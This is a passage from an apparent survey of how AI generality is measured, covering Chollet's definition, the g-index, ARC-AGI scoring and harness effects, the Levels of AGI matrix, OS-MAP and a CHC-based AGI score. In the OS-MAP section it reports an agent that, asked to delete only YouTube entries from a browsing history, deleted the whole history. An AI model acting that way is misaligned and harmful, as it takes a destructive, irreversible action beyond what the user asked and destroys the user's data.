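Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable, and for a task such as driving through a city, no one knows the shortest adequate program or how much of it a given learner already contains. This is especially hard to determine for a large language model, whose starting state includes whatever it absorbed from an enormous body of text. The tester would also need to know which curricula are possible and how likely each one is. Chollet calls it generally impractical to quantify prior knowledge in full. He offers the formula as a guide for research and test design, and doesn't claim it is the only correct definition.

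The choice of reference machine matters less here than in universal intelligence, because a few extra bits barely change the ratio between the lengths of two programs that are each thousands of bits long. A machine with the solution built in would still distort the result.

*Towards A Measure of General Machine Intelligence* (Venkatasubramanian, Kar and colleagues, 2021) replaced each uncomputable term with a measurable one. The system being tested reads a request in English, such as searching Google and saving the results to a file, and answers with a program in the form of a diagram of ready-made blocks joined by arrows. The difference $\Delta$ between two diagrams is based on the largest structure they share and ranges from 0 (identical) to 1 (nothing in common). The system's performance $\theta$ is $1 - \Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the difference between its program and a reference program.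 The novelty of a task, $\Omega$, is the smallest $\Delta$ between its reference program and any program in the training set.

The resulting score, the g-index, averages over $n$ test tasks:

$$g = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \sqrt{e^{12\theta_j} \sum_i W_i\, \frac{e^{10\,\Omega_{ij}}}{\rho + E_i}}$$

The inner sum runs over the groups of similar tasks in the training set. $W_i$ is $1/(1+\log_2 N_i)$, where $N_i$ is the number of training examples in group $i$, so more examples lower the score. $E_i$ is the base-2 logarithm of the computing power used on the group multiplied by the training time. $\rho$ stands for priors.

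Venkatasubramanian and colleagues trained four language models further on 16 kinds of task. The three best results were:

| Model | Training examples | Computation (quadrillions of operations) | Performance $\theta$ | g-index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-345M | 2,560 | 128 | 0.697 | 7,903 |
| GPT-Neo-2.7B | 2,560 | 8,969 | 0.682 | 6,421 |
| GPT2-1.5B | 5,120 | 5,927 | 0.708 | 6,390 |

The smallest model came first because it performed nearly as well as the best one with far less computation and half the examples, which is the kind of result Chollet's definition calls for. But the test assigned $\rho$ the same negligible constant for every model, though all of them had already learned from large amounts of text. The g-index therefore leaves out the priors that Chollet most wanted to control. The test tasks were also close to the training tasks, with an average $\Omega$ of 0.09. And Venkatasubramanian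 and colleagues chose the constants from trends in their experiments, so they largely decided how much skill counts relative to savings in computation and examples. With their constants, a gain of 0.1 in $\theta$ multiplies a task's contribution by about 1.8.

They accept that the index is incomplete, and suggest measuring a prior by testing a system with and without it. This could work for a hand-written rule, but a language model's main prior is its original training, and removing that would leave hardly anything to test.

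### Grid puzzles as a substitute

Chollet's practical substitute was a set of 1,000 puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1. It tries to hold priors and experience constant instead of measuring them. Each task has its own rule, and the test-taker sees only 3.3 examples of it on average. The tasks assume only "core knowledge", which some developmental psychologists think humans are born with: objects persist, some of them pursue goals, small numbers can be counted and compared, and shapes have a basic geometry. They contain no words or pictures of real things.

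Here is a miniature task in the same style, invented for illustration. Digits stand for colours and dots for empty cells.

```
                  Input        Output

First example     7 . . .      7 . . 7
                  7 2 . .      7 2 2 7
                  . 2 . .      . 2 2 .

Second example    . 3 . .      . 3 3 .
                  3 3 . .      3 3 3 3
                  5 . . .      5 . . 5

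Test              . . . 4      ?
                  . . 6 .
                  . . 4 4
```

The rows of the answer are 4 . . 4, then . 6 6 ., then 4 4 4 4. Both examples fit the rule "copy the left half onto the right in mirror image", but that rule would leave the test grid blank. The test is a small example of generalization difficulty because the solver has to see that the finished pictures are symmetrical and fill in whichever half is missing.

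Real grids have up to 30 cells on each side and ten colours. The test-taker builds the output grid from scratch, including its height and width, and gets credit only if every cell is right. The score is the share of tasks solved. Chollet originally allowed three attempts at each test grid.

Chollet later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests and an annual contest. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026), in *ARC-AGI-3*, describes how the three versions differ:

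| Version | Released | What the test-taker does | What the version should measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | Infers a rule from a few pairs of grids | Whether a system can learn an unfamiliar rule from very little data |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | The same, with several steps, rules applied in sequence, or symbols to interpret | How well that reasoning holds up as the rules become more complex |
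| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Plays unfamiliar games without instructions | Exploring, modelling the game, finding the goal and planning, all in few actions |

People spend about 30 seconds on an average ARC-AGI-1 task and 300 seconds on an average ARC-AGI-2 task. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people scored 97% and 98% on the private ARC-AGI-1 tasks and together solved all of them. It also reports that between two and ten members of the public tried each ARC-AGI-2 task, and at least two of them solved it. The foundation's claim that humans can solve 100% of the tasks therefore means that a group can solve them all, not that a typical person can.

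AI systems took years to catch up. The winner of the first contest, in 2020, solved about 20% of the private ARC-AGI-1 tasks by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. Scores in the 2024 contest reached 53.5%, thanks to entries that kept training on each puzzle's examples during the test. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2, according to the technology news site The Decoder.

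### How ARC-AGI-3 counts actions

An ARC-AGI-3 game appears as a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player has at most five keys, an undo button and the ability to click on a cell. Nothing happens between turns. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or what counts as winning. The first level is an easy introduction, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. There are 25 public games for demonstration, 55 semi-private ones for testing commercial models, and 55 fully private ones for the contest.

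The human baseline comes from ordinary people playing a game for the first time. Ten people played each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them completed. For each level, it ranks the players who finished by how many actions they took and picks the "upper median", which is the third-best player when four or five finished. The baseline therefore describes only people who completed the level.

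Let $h_l$ be the human baseline for level $l$ and $a_l$ the number of actions the system took. The level score is

$$S_l = \min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h_l}{a_l}\right)^2$$

and zero if the system didn't finish. Level $l$ has weight $l$, so later levels count for more. For a game with $n$ levels, of which the system finished the first $k$, the game score is

$$G = \min\left(\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l},\ \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l\, S_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l}\right)$$

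The total, called Relative Human Action Efficiency, is the average of $G$ over all the games. Here is an invented game with five levels:

| Level | Weight | Human baseline | System's actions | Level score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 40 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 3 | 20 | 25 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 4 | 30 | 60 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 5 | 40 | Not finished | 0 |

The weighted level scores add up to 4.42, and dividing by the total weight of 15 gives 0.295. The first term in the formula caps the game score at 10/15, or 0.667, because the system finished only four of the five levels. The second term is already below that cap, so the system scores 29.5%.

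The system loses 33 points for not finishing the fifth level and another 37 for the extra actions on levels 2 to 4. Without squaring, it would have lost only 24 for those actions. With squaring, a system that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets only a quarter of the credit. The foundation also stops a run at five times the human median number of actions, so a system that needs more gets nothing for the level instead of a few per cent. The paper's text and formula give different upper limits for a level score. The text limits it to 115%, but the printed formula squares the 1.15 and so allows 132%. This affects only systems that beat the human baseline, and the limit on $G$ still prevents any game from scoring above 100%.

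Only moves in the game count as actions, so reasoning, calls to software tools and retries inside the model don't add to the total. The action count is thus a rough stand-in for the experience term in Chollet's formula. It doesn't capture prior knowledge, which the games are supposed to make irrelevant.

### Results since March 2026

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%. The news aggregator Particle News reported that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest score at launch, 0.37%. The April revision of the paper *ARC-AGI-3* ranks Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 first, with 0.50%. Six months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored close to the maximum under one of two test conditions.

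| Date | Model | Foundation's minimal harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | – |
| March 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.40% | – |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 0.20% | – |
| March 2026 | Grok-4.20 | 0.10% | – |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The launch figures in the table are the revised ones. The Astra results come from *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which the ARC Prize foundation published on 3 September. With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The leading models tend either to misunderstand a game or to play it about as efficiently as a person, so their scores depend mainly on how many levels they solve and less on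 how efficiently they solve them. The foundation had expected AI systems to need many more actions than people even when they succeeded.

The newest results are from December. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with a provider adapter. The best contest entries scored 72.56% on ARC-AGI-3 and 91.25% on the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks, on which the previous year's winner scored 24%. Faisal wrote for Paktechstan, a small technology site, so these figures deserve more caution than those the foundation published.

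### A score for the model or for the whole system

Both September scores are for the same model, Astra. In the foundation's Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote for itself. The Provider Adapter used OpenAI's memory-management features, which preserved the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations so that earlier work stayed available.

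| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapter with reasoning effort set to none than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. Reasoning effort made little difference to the score in the adapter but a large difference in the Standard harness. The Standard score seems to partly reflect how well a model writes notes for itself, and extra reasoning seems to help it write better ones.

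OpenAI had already complained about this in July, when its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described running GPT-5.6 Sol with retained reasoning and condensed history. Sol finished all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first level in the official harness. According to The Decoder, OpenAI argues that a benchmark always measures the technical setup along with the model. The foundation replied that it leaves out each company's special settings to keep the comparison fair.

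Both positions are reasonable because the two scores measure different things. The Standard harness shows how models compare under the same restrictions, while the adapter shows what a customer could get from the product with its memory features switched on. ARC Prize now publishes both scores with labels. A score from one setup can't be meaningfully compared with a score from the other, but news reports, including one that TNW later corrected, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. In the same harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol scored 7.8%.

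A harness can also contain a solution that people worked out. Before the launch, the foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tried them on the rest of the public set. In a variant of one game, Opus 4.6 scored 0% alone and 97.1% with a harness from Duke University. In another game, the model scored 0% with or without the harness. The harness evidently contained strategies that suited some games but not others, so the high score partly measured its designers' insight. OpenAI's memory features, by contrast, store and condense a conversation on any subject.

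That distinction matters for a claim by Strands Agents, which develops an open-source harness. It reports that Opus 5 scored 99.95% with its software, compared with the official 30.16%. If the software contains nothing specific to these games, the result would suggest that limited memory and tools held Opus 5 back more than any inability to learn. But the figure is self-reported, and a high score on the public games would prove little, because the foundation has released a program that scores 100% on them by replaying moves that people made.

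Contest entries are whole systems too. In the entry that led at the end of June, a small open-source language model writes and runs Python code to solve each game (ARC Prize, 2026). A similar system won in December with 72.56%, but that score can't be compared with Astra's 62.7% because the contest uses different games from those that commercial models play.

A study of generality and controllability should use the same harness to measure both. If the controllability test uses a product with persistent memory and tools, a generality score from the Standard harness is for a weaker system than the one tested for controllability.

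### How well the puzzles represent learning

Even a perfectly fair ARC-AGI score would cover a small part of what there is to learn. All the tasks use coloured grids, and none involves language, physical skill or dealing with other people. In 2019 Chollet acknowledged that nobody had shown that ARC scores predict anything outside the test, and called his hopes for it "highly speculative". His supporting evidence was that people who do well on similar intelligence tests tend to do well at mental tasks generally. But he rejects the same inference for chess. Skill at a puzzle is evidence of a person's wider ability because of how people acquire skill, and machines may acquire it differently.

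ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* argues that the games isolate novelty, ambiguity, planning and adaptation, which real tasks also demand. If so, a system that can't handle these demands in a simple game will probably struggle with them elsewhere. Success in the games is weaker evidence of how a system will do elsewhere, and after Astra's result the foundation declined to call the model AGI because the games are predictable, closed-ended and far simpler than the real world. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports similar doubts from outside researchers.

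It is also hard to establish how varied the test's games are. To check that two games differ, the foundation asks whether one program that solves both could be at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined. Two identical games would only just meet that condition, because one program is half as long as two copies of it. The check can therefore catch near-duplicates, but many games that share most of their structure could still count as different. Chollet once suggested a broader alternative in which a system is trained on one video game and then scored on how much practice it needs to learn others that its developers had never seen.

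Developers can also train models for the puzzle format. The foundation believes this happened with the first two versions, by accident or on purpose. A model can generate millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on its own successful reasoning. Eventually the private puzzles contain little that is new to the model. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly matched numbers to ARC's colours even though the prompt mentioned neither the colours nor ARC.

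ARC-AGI-3 therefore keeps most of its games secret, and the private games are deliberately unlike the public ones. The foundation reports no official scores on public games and tries to exclude specially prepared systems. These rules make it harder to memorise particular games, but no harder to train on thousands of similar ones. Companies usually keep their training data secret, so outsiders can't tell how much of the rise from 0.5% to 62.7% came from such training.

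A harder problem is that Chollet's formula divides by prior knowledge, which ARC-AGI doesn't measure. The defence is that knowledge beyond the basics shouldn't help with these tasks, but *ARC-AGI-3* itself argues that the reasoning of current models depends on how well their training covers a domain, and that dense enough practice can remove the need to adapt at all. Under Chollet's stricter 2019 rules, a system with more extensive priors than the test assumes shouldn't take it, and language models trained on much of the internet plainly have such priors. Their scores show that they can solve unfamiliar puzzles, which is impressive, but not how efficiently they acquired that ability.

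Cost is easier to observe. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game. The foundation paid its human testers about $12.78 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one they solved. It estimates that the electricity equivalent of a tester's brain activity would cost less than a tenth of a cent per game. Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline, so it needed less experience within the game, but it used far more money and energy. Chollet had noted that a definition could include computation or energy, but he left them out of the formula. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots cost beside the score so readers can see the trade-off, but it includes no rule for how many points a dollar should be worth.

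Few current systems have comparable scores. Nobody has computed Chollet's formula for any of them, and the g-index covers four models from 2021 or earlier. On ARC-AGI-3, the seven models in the results table have scores from the foundation's minimal harness. The foundation has tested a few others, including GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, but the software developer Simon Willison noted when Astra came out that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had no published result. Only two Astra models have reported scores in the Provider Adapter, both near the maximum. Four of the seven minimal-harness scores are 0.5% or lower, so any correlation between the seven scores and controllability would depend almost entirely on the other three models, Sol, Opus 5 and Astra.

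## The Levels of AGI matrix of performance and generality

*Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2024), the conference version of their 2023 paper, presents Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI framework, which places each system in a grid. The row shows how well the system performs, and the column shows whether it handles a narrow or a wide range of tasks. The framework rates what a system can do, regardless of how it came to do it. A program with every answer built in would therefore get full credit, although it scores zero under Chollet's formula.

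### The grid

From Level 2 upwards, the percentiles are relative to adults who have the relevant skill. Morris and colleagues chose the examples in 2023.

| Level | Minimum performance on most tasks | Narrow (a clearly defined task or set of tasks) | General (a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | – | Calculators, compilers | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the work |
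| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | 50th percentile | Siri, Alexa, IBM's Watson; language models on tasks such as short essays | None |
| 3: Expert | 90th percentile | Grammarly, the image generators Imagen and DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4: Exceptional | 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
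| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | None |

Level 4 was originally called "Virtuoso". The September 2025 revision uses the new name but keeps the examples from 2023. A Level 5 general system would be an artificial superintelligence, which Morris and colleagues think might also do things people can't do at all, such as communicating with animals.

These placements are judgements by Morris and colleagues, who call them approximate and say that unambiguous classification would need a standard benchmark, which they don't provide. They rated DALL-E 2 as Expert because its pictures were better than most people could draw, but not as Exceptional because it sometimes drew hands with the wrong number of fingers. That reasoning doesn't match their threshold, since a system can draw better than most people and still draw worse than most illustrators. They also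 suspected that DALL-E 2 was only Competent in practice, because few users could write prompts good enough to produce its best pictures.

### The principles and the autonomy scale

Morris and colleagues compared nine earlier accounts of AGI, from the Turing test to OpenAI's charter, and drew six principles from them:

1. Judge what a system can do, not how it does it. It doesn't have to think like a person or be conscious.
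2. Consider both generality and performance.
3. Require cognitive tasks, and metacognitive ones such as learning a skill or knowing when to ask for help, but not physical tasks.
4. Count what a system could do, even if nobody has deployed it.
5. Test things that people value in real life, even if they are hard to grade automatically.
6. Define stages along the way instead of a single endpoint.

Rival definitions can fit on one grid because of the sixth principle. Morris and colleagues think the Competent level is probably the best fit for many earlier definitions of AGI, including Legg's, and they match OpenAI's "most economically valuable work" definition to the Exceptional level. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's claim that language models were already AGI in 2023 corresponds to the Emerging level.

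Autonomy has a separate scale, because whoever deploys a system decides how much to leave to it.

| Autonomy level | Who does what | Example | Likely to become practical with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | A person does everything | Sketching with a pencil | – |
| 1: Tool | A person controls the task and automates small parts of it | Using a grammar checker | Competent Narrow AI |
| 2: Consultant | The AI does substantial work, but only on request | Summarising documents | Expert Narrow AI or Emerging AGI |
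| 3: Collaborator | A person and the AI work as equals | Training against a chess program | Expert Narrow AI or Competent AGI |
| 4: Expert | The AI leads, and a person guides it or does subtasks | Advancing research on protein folding | Expert AGI |
| 5: Agent | The AI works with full autonomy | A personal assistant that runs itself | Exceptional AGI or superintelligence |

A general system can become a useful consultant at a lower performance level than a narrow one because general systems perform unevenly across tasks. An Emerging AGI may already be competent or even expert at the task someone needs done.

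The top level is hard to use in studies of controllability. Morris and colleagues say their definition of Level 5 assumes that the system behaves as people intend without continuous oversight and consults them when needed. A system that runs unattended and ignores its instructions therefore has no obvious place on the scale, but studies of controllability need to include such systems.

### What filling a cell would take

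To place a system in the matrix by measurement, a tester would need a list of tasks. Morris and colleagues want it to cover language, mathematics, spatial and social reasoning, creativity and learning, with some open-ended tasks that people would have to grade. Showing that a system falls short of a level is fairly easy, because the tester only has to find things that people can typically do and the system can't. Showing that it has reached a level is harder, because testers have to keep adding tasks until any remaining failures are too unusual to matter in practice. But if the list keeps growing, a system's rating can change even when the system hasn't, and systems rated in different years will have taken different tests.

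Morris and colleagues also leave open whether some tasks should be compulsory. Learning new skills is the obvious candidate, since it appears in the general column's heading. Burnell and colleagues note that many current systems learn only during training or from their current input. If the general column required retaining a new skill for weeks, these systems couldn't qualify for it, however well they did on other tasks. ChatGPT's place there suggests that its raters either accepted learning within a conversation or didn't treat learning as compulsory.

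Each task also needs its own sample of skilled adults, so testers have to decide who counts as skilled. The median is a more demanding standard for patent law, where the group might include only patent lawyers, than for letter writing, where it includes nearly every literate adult. Testers must also decide which tools these people may use. For example, Morris and colleagues suggest comparing a self-driving car with a driver who has modern safety aids, because that is the realistic alternative.

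The samples would have to be large. Suppose a system is better than exactly 95% of skilled adults, which makes it an Expert. In a random sample of 20 such adults, it would beat all of them about 36% of the time ($0.95^{20}$) and could be wrongly rated Exceptional. Reducing that chance to below 5% requires a sample of 59 people. A list of 200 tasks would then require 11,800 tests. No sample can prove that a system is better than every human, as Level 5 requires. Burnell and colleagues use the 99th percentile as the top mark in their framework, partly because the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify.

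There is also a gap between the first two levels. Level 1 (Emerging) covers systems about as good as an unskilled person, while Level 2 (Competent) starts at the median of skilled people. A system that programs better than 40% of programmers is far better than an unskilled person but doesn't qualify as Competent, so the tester would presumably have to rate it as Emerging, along with systems that can barely program.

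### One jagged system, two levels

Once every task has a level, the tester needs a rule for turning those levels into one rating. Let $s(L)$ be the share of tasks on which the system reaches level $L$ or higher, and let $q$ be the share that counts as "most". The rating is then

$$\text{rating} = \max\{L : s(L) \ge q\}$$

Morris and colleagues do not set a value for $q$. They expect it to be very high and give 90% as an example, but elsewhere they treat passing "the majority" of the benchmark as enough.

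The difference matters for a system with a jagged profile, which is very good at some tasks and very poor at others. Here is an invented model tested on 20 tasks:

| Level | Tasks at exactly this level | Tasks at this level or higher | $s(L)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5: Superhuman | 2 | 2 | 10% |
| 4: Exceptional | 4 | 6 | 30% |
| 3: Expert | 6 | 12 | 60% |
| 2: Competent | 3 | 15 | 75% |
| 1: Emerging | 4 | 19 | 95% |
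| Below Level 1 | 1 | 20 | 100% |

If "most" means more than half, the model is an Expert AGI, because it reaches Level 3 on 12 of the 20 tasks. If "most" means at least 90%, the model must reach a level on 18 tasks to earn that rating. It reaches Level 2 or higher on only 15, so it is an Emerging AGI, in the same cell as the chatbots of 2023. At 70%, the threshold is 14 tasks, so the model is a Competent AGI.

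The definition of "most" can also reverse a ranking. A model that is exactly Competent at all 20 tasks gets Level 2 under either reading. It ranks below the jagged model if "most" means a majority and above it if "most" means 90%.

The 90% reading seems closer to the ordinary meaning of "general", since under the majority reading an Expert AGI could be very bad at nearly half the tasks. But it hides the jagged model's strengths, which include outperforming at least 99% of skilled adults on six tasks. Those strengths can matter for safety. Morris and colleagues give the example of a system that becomes strong in chemical engineering before it can reason well about ethics. They recommend that developers publish the mixture of levels in a model's documentation. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) proposes profiles and metrics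 for this unevenness.

### Generality in degrees

Even if "most" had an agreed meaning, the grid would still have only two columns. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call it a valuable starting point but object that generality comes in degrees. They argue that forecasting a system's effects requires knowing how narrow or general it is. Their objection applies more to the columns than to the underlying definition, because the range of tasks on which a system reaches a threshold can be any size, but the grid doesn't record that range. A system that moves from Emerging AGI to Expert AGI performs better on most tasks but stays in the same column.

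Kasirzadeh and Gabriel propose five levels based on mastery of task domains, plus a zero for systems that can't do anything:

| Level | What the system can do |
|---|---|
| G.1: Single speciality | Master one task, such as one game, without transferring that ability even to closely related ones |
| G.2: Task domain mastery | Master a set of closely related tasks, such as board games |
| G.3: Multiple task domain mastery | Work successfully in domains that need different abilities, such as language, logic and creativity |
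| G.4: Majority task domain mastery | Work successfully in most domains of human cognitive tasks |
| G.5: Fully general | Do all human cognitive tasks in every domain |

This scale separates some systems that the original grid puts together. Morris and colleagues put AlphaGo in the narrow column and would put a fully self-driving car there too. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate AlphaGo G.1 and the Waymo car G.2, because driving combines several related tasks.

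AlphaZero is harder to grade because its level depends on what counts as the "system". The learning algorithm learned chess, shogi and Go, which suggests G.2, but it trained a separate network for each game, and each network on its own would be G.1.

One drawback of the extra levels is that "mastery" and "successfully" aren't tied to percentiles. ChatGPT-3.5 gets G.3, although Morris and colleagues judged that ChatGPT was close to an unskilled person on most tasks, so "successfully" must mean something much weaker than matching skilled adults. G.4 also depends on a majority of domains, so a tester would have to decide where one domain ends and the next begins. G.3 is also very wide, since it includes both ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools, even though the second can also operate a computer.

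### OS-MAP, a scored grid for computer use

Testing is easier within a single area. In *OS-MAP*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a depth-by-breadth grid for everyday computer use and tested AI agents on its tasks. They cited the Levels of AGI framework as a model for the grid.

Depth in OS-MAP is the amount of work the user can hand over. At L1, the user specifies each basic operation and the agent carries it out. At L2, the user states a goal and the agent plans the steps under predictable conditions. An L3 agent also handles surprises such as pop-up windows, and an L4 agent coordinates a long job across several applications. An L5 agent would offer help before the user asks, but the benchmark has no tasks at that level.

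Breadth has three grades. An S1 agent handles one scenario, such as managing a calendar. An S2 agent handles several scenarios in one domain, and an S3 agent handles several in each of most or all of six domains: work, study, life services, entertainment, creative production and system management. Chen and colleagues derived these domains and their 45 scenarios from data on how people use apps and computers, which is more principled than choosing tasks that are easy to test.

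The benchmark has 416 tasks in 15 applications. The agent sees only screenshots and responds with mouse and keyboard actions. When it finishes or runs out of steps, a program checks whether the computer has ended up in the required state and awards 1 or 0. The table shows the success rates of some of the agents and of people:

| Agent | All 416 tasks | L1 (25 tasks) | L2 (234) | L3 (115) | L4 (42) |
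|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 71.9% | 96.0% | 74.8% | 65.2% | 59.5% |
| GPT-4o planning, GUI-Actor-7B clicking | 11.5% | 40.0% | 15.1% | 1.8% | 0.0% |
| UI-TARS-72B, trained for computer use | 11.4% | 48.0% | 14.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.5% | 8.0% | 10.6% | 2.7% | 2.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.1% | 0.0% | 3.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | 1.9% | 12.0% | 1.3% | 1.7% | 0.0% |

Gemini's 2.4% at L4 amounts to one task, the only one any of the ten agents solved at that level. The agents had planning problems even on simpler tasks. One was asked to delete only the YouTube entries from a user's browsing history and deleted the entire history. All of these models date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence of how current agents perform.

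Some failures were due more to the harness than to the task. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet issued a command to open the file manager when the harness accepted only basic mouse and keyboard actions. Chen and colleagues attribute about 15% of failures to such poor instruction following. These errors may help explain why Claude solved none of the L1 tasks, which should have been the easiest.

The main results cover only depth. Chen and colleagues also charted agents by both depth and breadth, but they describe the analysis behind the chart as "subjective and heuristic". For commercial products such as Microsoft Copilot, they relied on official descriptions, users' discussions and their own experience. The benchmark could support a measured breadth score, because every task belongs to a domain. With six domains and four depth levels, each combination would have about 17 tasks on average. But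 someone would have to decide what success rate an agent needs before it "handles" a scenario, and how many domains count as "most or all".

OS-MAP also changes what the performance axis measures. Morris and colleagues measure performance by comparing a system with skilled people, and they rate autonomy on a separate scale. Depth, the corresponding axis in OS-MAP, is close to a measure of autonomy. If a study used an agent's position on the OS-MAP grid as its generality score, the score would already include some loss of human control, which is also the problem with using OpenAI's definition of AGI.

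### Current systems

Nobody appears to have used measurements to place a current system in the original matrix. In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues, who include Morris and Legg, wrote that there was still no clear framework for measuring progress toward AGI, and they illustrated their own framework with hypothetical systems. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) tests real models but compares them with a well-educated adult, so its scores don't translate into percentiles of skilled adults. The "Emerging" label for language models therefore rests on a judgement made in September 2023, and newer models may well have moved beyond that level.

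Even a measured placement would still be coarse. A general system that improves from the 50th to the 89th percentile on every task stays in the Competent cell, while one that improves from the 49th to the 50th moves up a level. The matrix doesn't distinguish between systems in the same cell, so if every language model in a study were in one cell, researchers couldn't compute a correlation between generality and controllability.

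## Scores built from a list of human abilities

Testers who use the Levels of AGI matrix have to write their own list of tasks. Two recent frameworks draw on the work of psychologists, who face a similar problem when they decide what an intelligence test should include. Each uses an ability battery, a set of tests arranged by human mental ability, such as memory or reasoning. A system counts as general if it can do what people can do in every part of the battery.

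### The Cattell-Horn-Carroll model

The most widely used classification of human abilities is the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) model, which combines the work of psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. It is based on factor analysis, a statistical method for grouping tests on which the same people tend to score high or low. Suppose people who are good at repeating digits backwards also tend to be good at alphabetising a list of words in their heads, but their vocabulary is harder to predict. Factor analysis would group the first two tests together, and a psychologist might conclude that both draw on working memory.

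The model has three layers. The bottom layer contains dozens of narrow abilities, such as working out a rule from examples. The middle layer groups these into broad abilities, such as reasoning and processing speed. The top layer is a single general factor, called *g*, which is included because people who do well in one broad ability tend to do well in the others. By the 2000s, almost all the major intelligence tests that psychologists give to individuals had moved towards this design. Critics of the model include Gary Canivez and Eric Youngstrom, who set out empirical and clinical challenges to it in 2019.

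### The AGI score

In October 2025, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and 32 co-authors, including the CHC researcher Kevin McGrew, adapted the CHC model to machines. Their paper, *A Definition of AGI*, defines AGI as AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each. They derived ten domains from the CHC broad abilities and made each worth 10% of the total score, with 100% counting as AGI.

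| Domain (10 points each) | Example of a test | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out a hidden card-sorting rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a few nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
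| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address the user gave earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the path to the centre of a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe a talk | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy as much text as possible in 60 seconds | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

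GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4. Of these, 17 came from reasoning, vision and hearing, where GPT-4 had scored zero, and 13 came from domains where GPT-4 already had some points. Both models scored zero for storing new long-term memories, a deficit that Hendrycks and colleagues compare to amnesia.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks and give examples, but let graders use the best tests available at the time rather than a fixed exam. This makes it harder for a developer to train a model on the exact questions, and graders can also rephrase questions to catch memorised answers. But different graders can reach different totals, so readers have to judge whether a grader was reasonable. A three-point gap between scores might disappear with a different grader, though a 30-point gap probably wouldn't.

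The "well-educated adult" is also a description rather than a group of people who took the tests. A full score requires mastery in every domain, which is more than a college degree implies. The sample questions ask for the shape of a sulphur tetrafluoride molecule, the role of Iran's Guardian Council and the use of contrapposto in ancient sculpture. Few graduates could answer all three. The published results include no scores for people, so nobody knows what an ordinary graduate would get. GPT-5's score of 57% therefore doesn't mean that it is 57% of the way to matching an ordinary graduate.

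Nobody appears to have published an AGI score for a model released in 2026. In August 2026, the website of *A Definition of AGI* still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. The best current models would probably score higher than GPT-5, at least in reasoning. That domain includes the kind of abstract reasoning that ARC-AGI tests, and ARC-AGI scores have risen sharply since GPT-5.

### Arithmetic and geometric means

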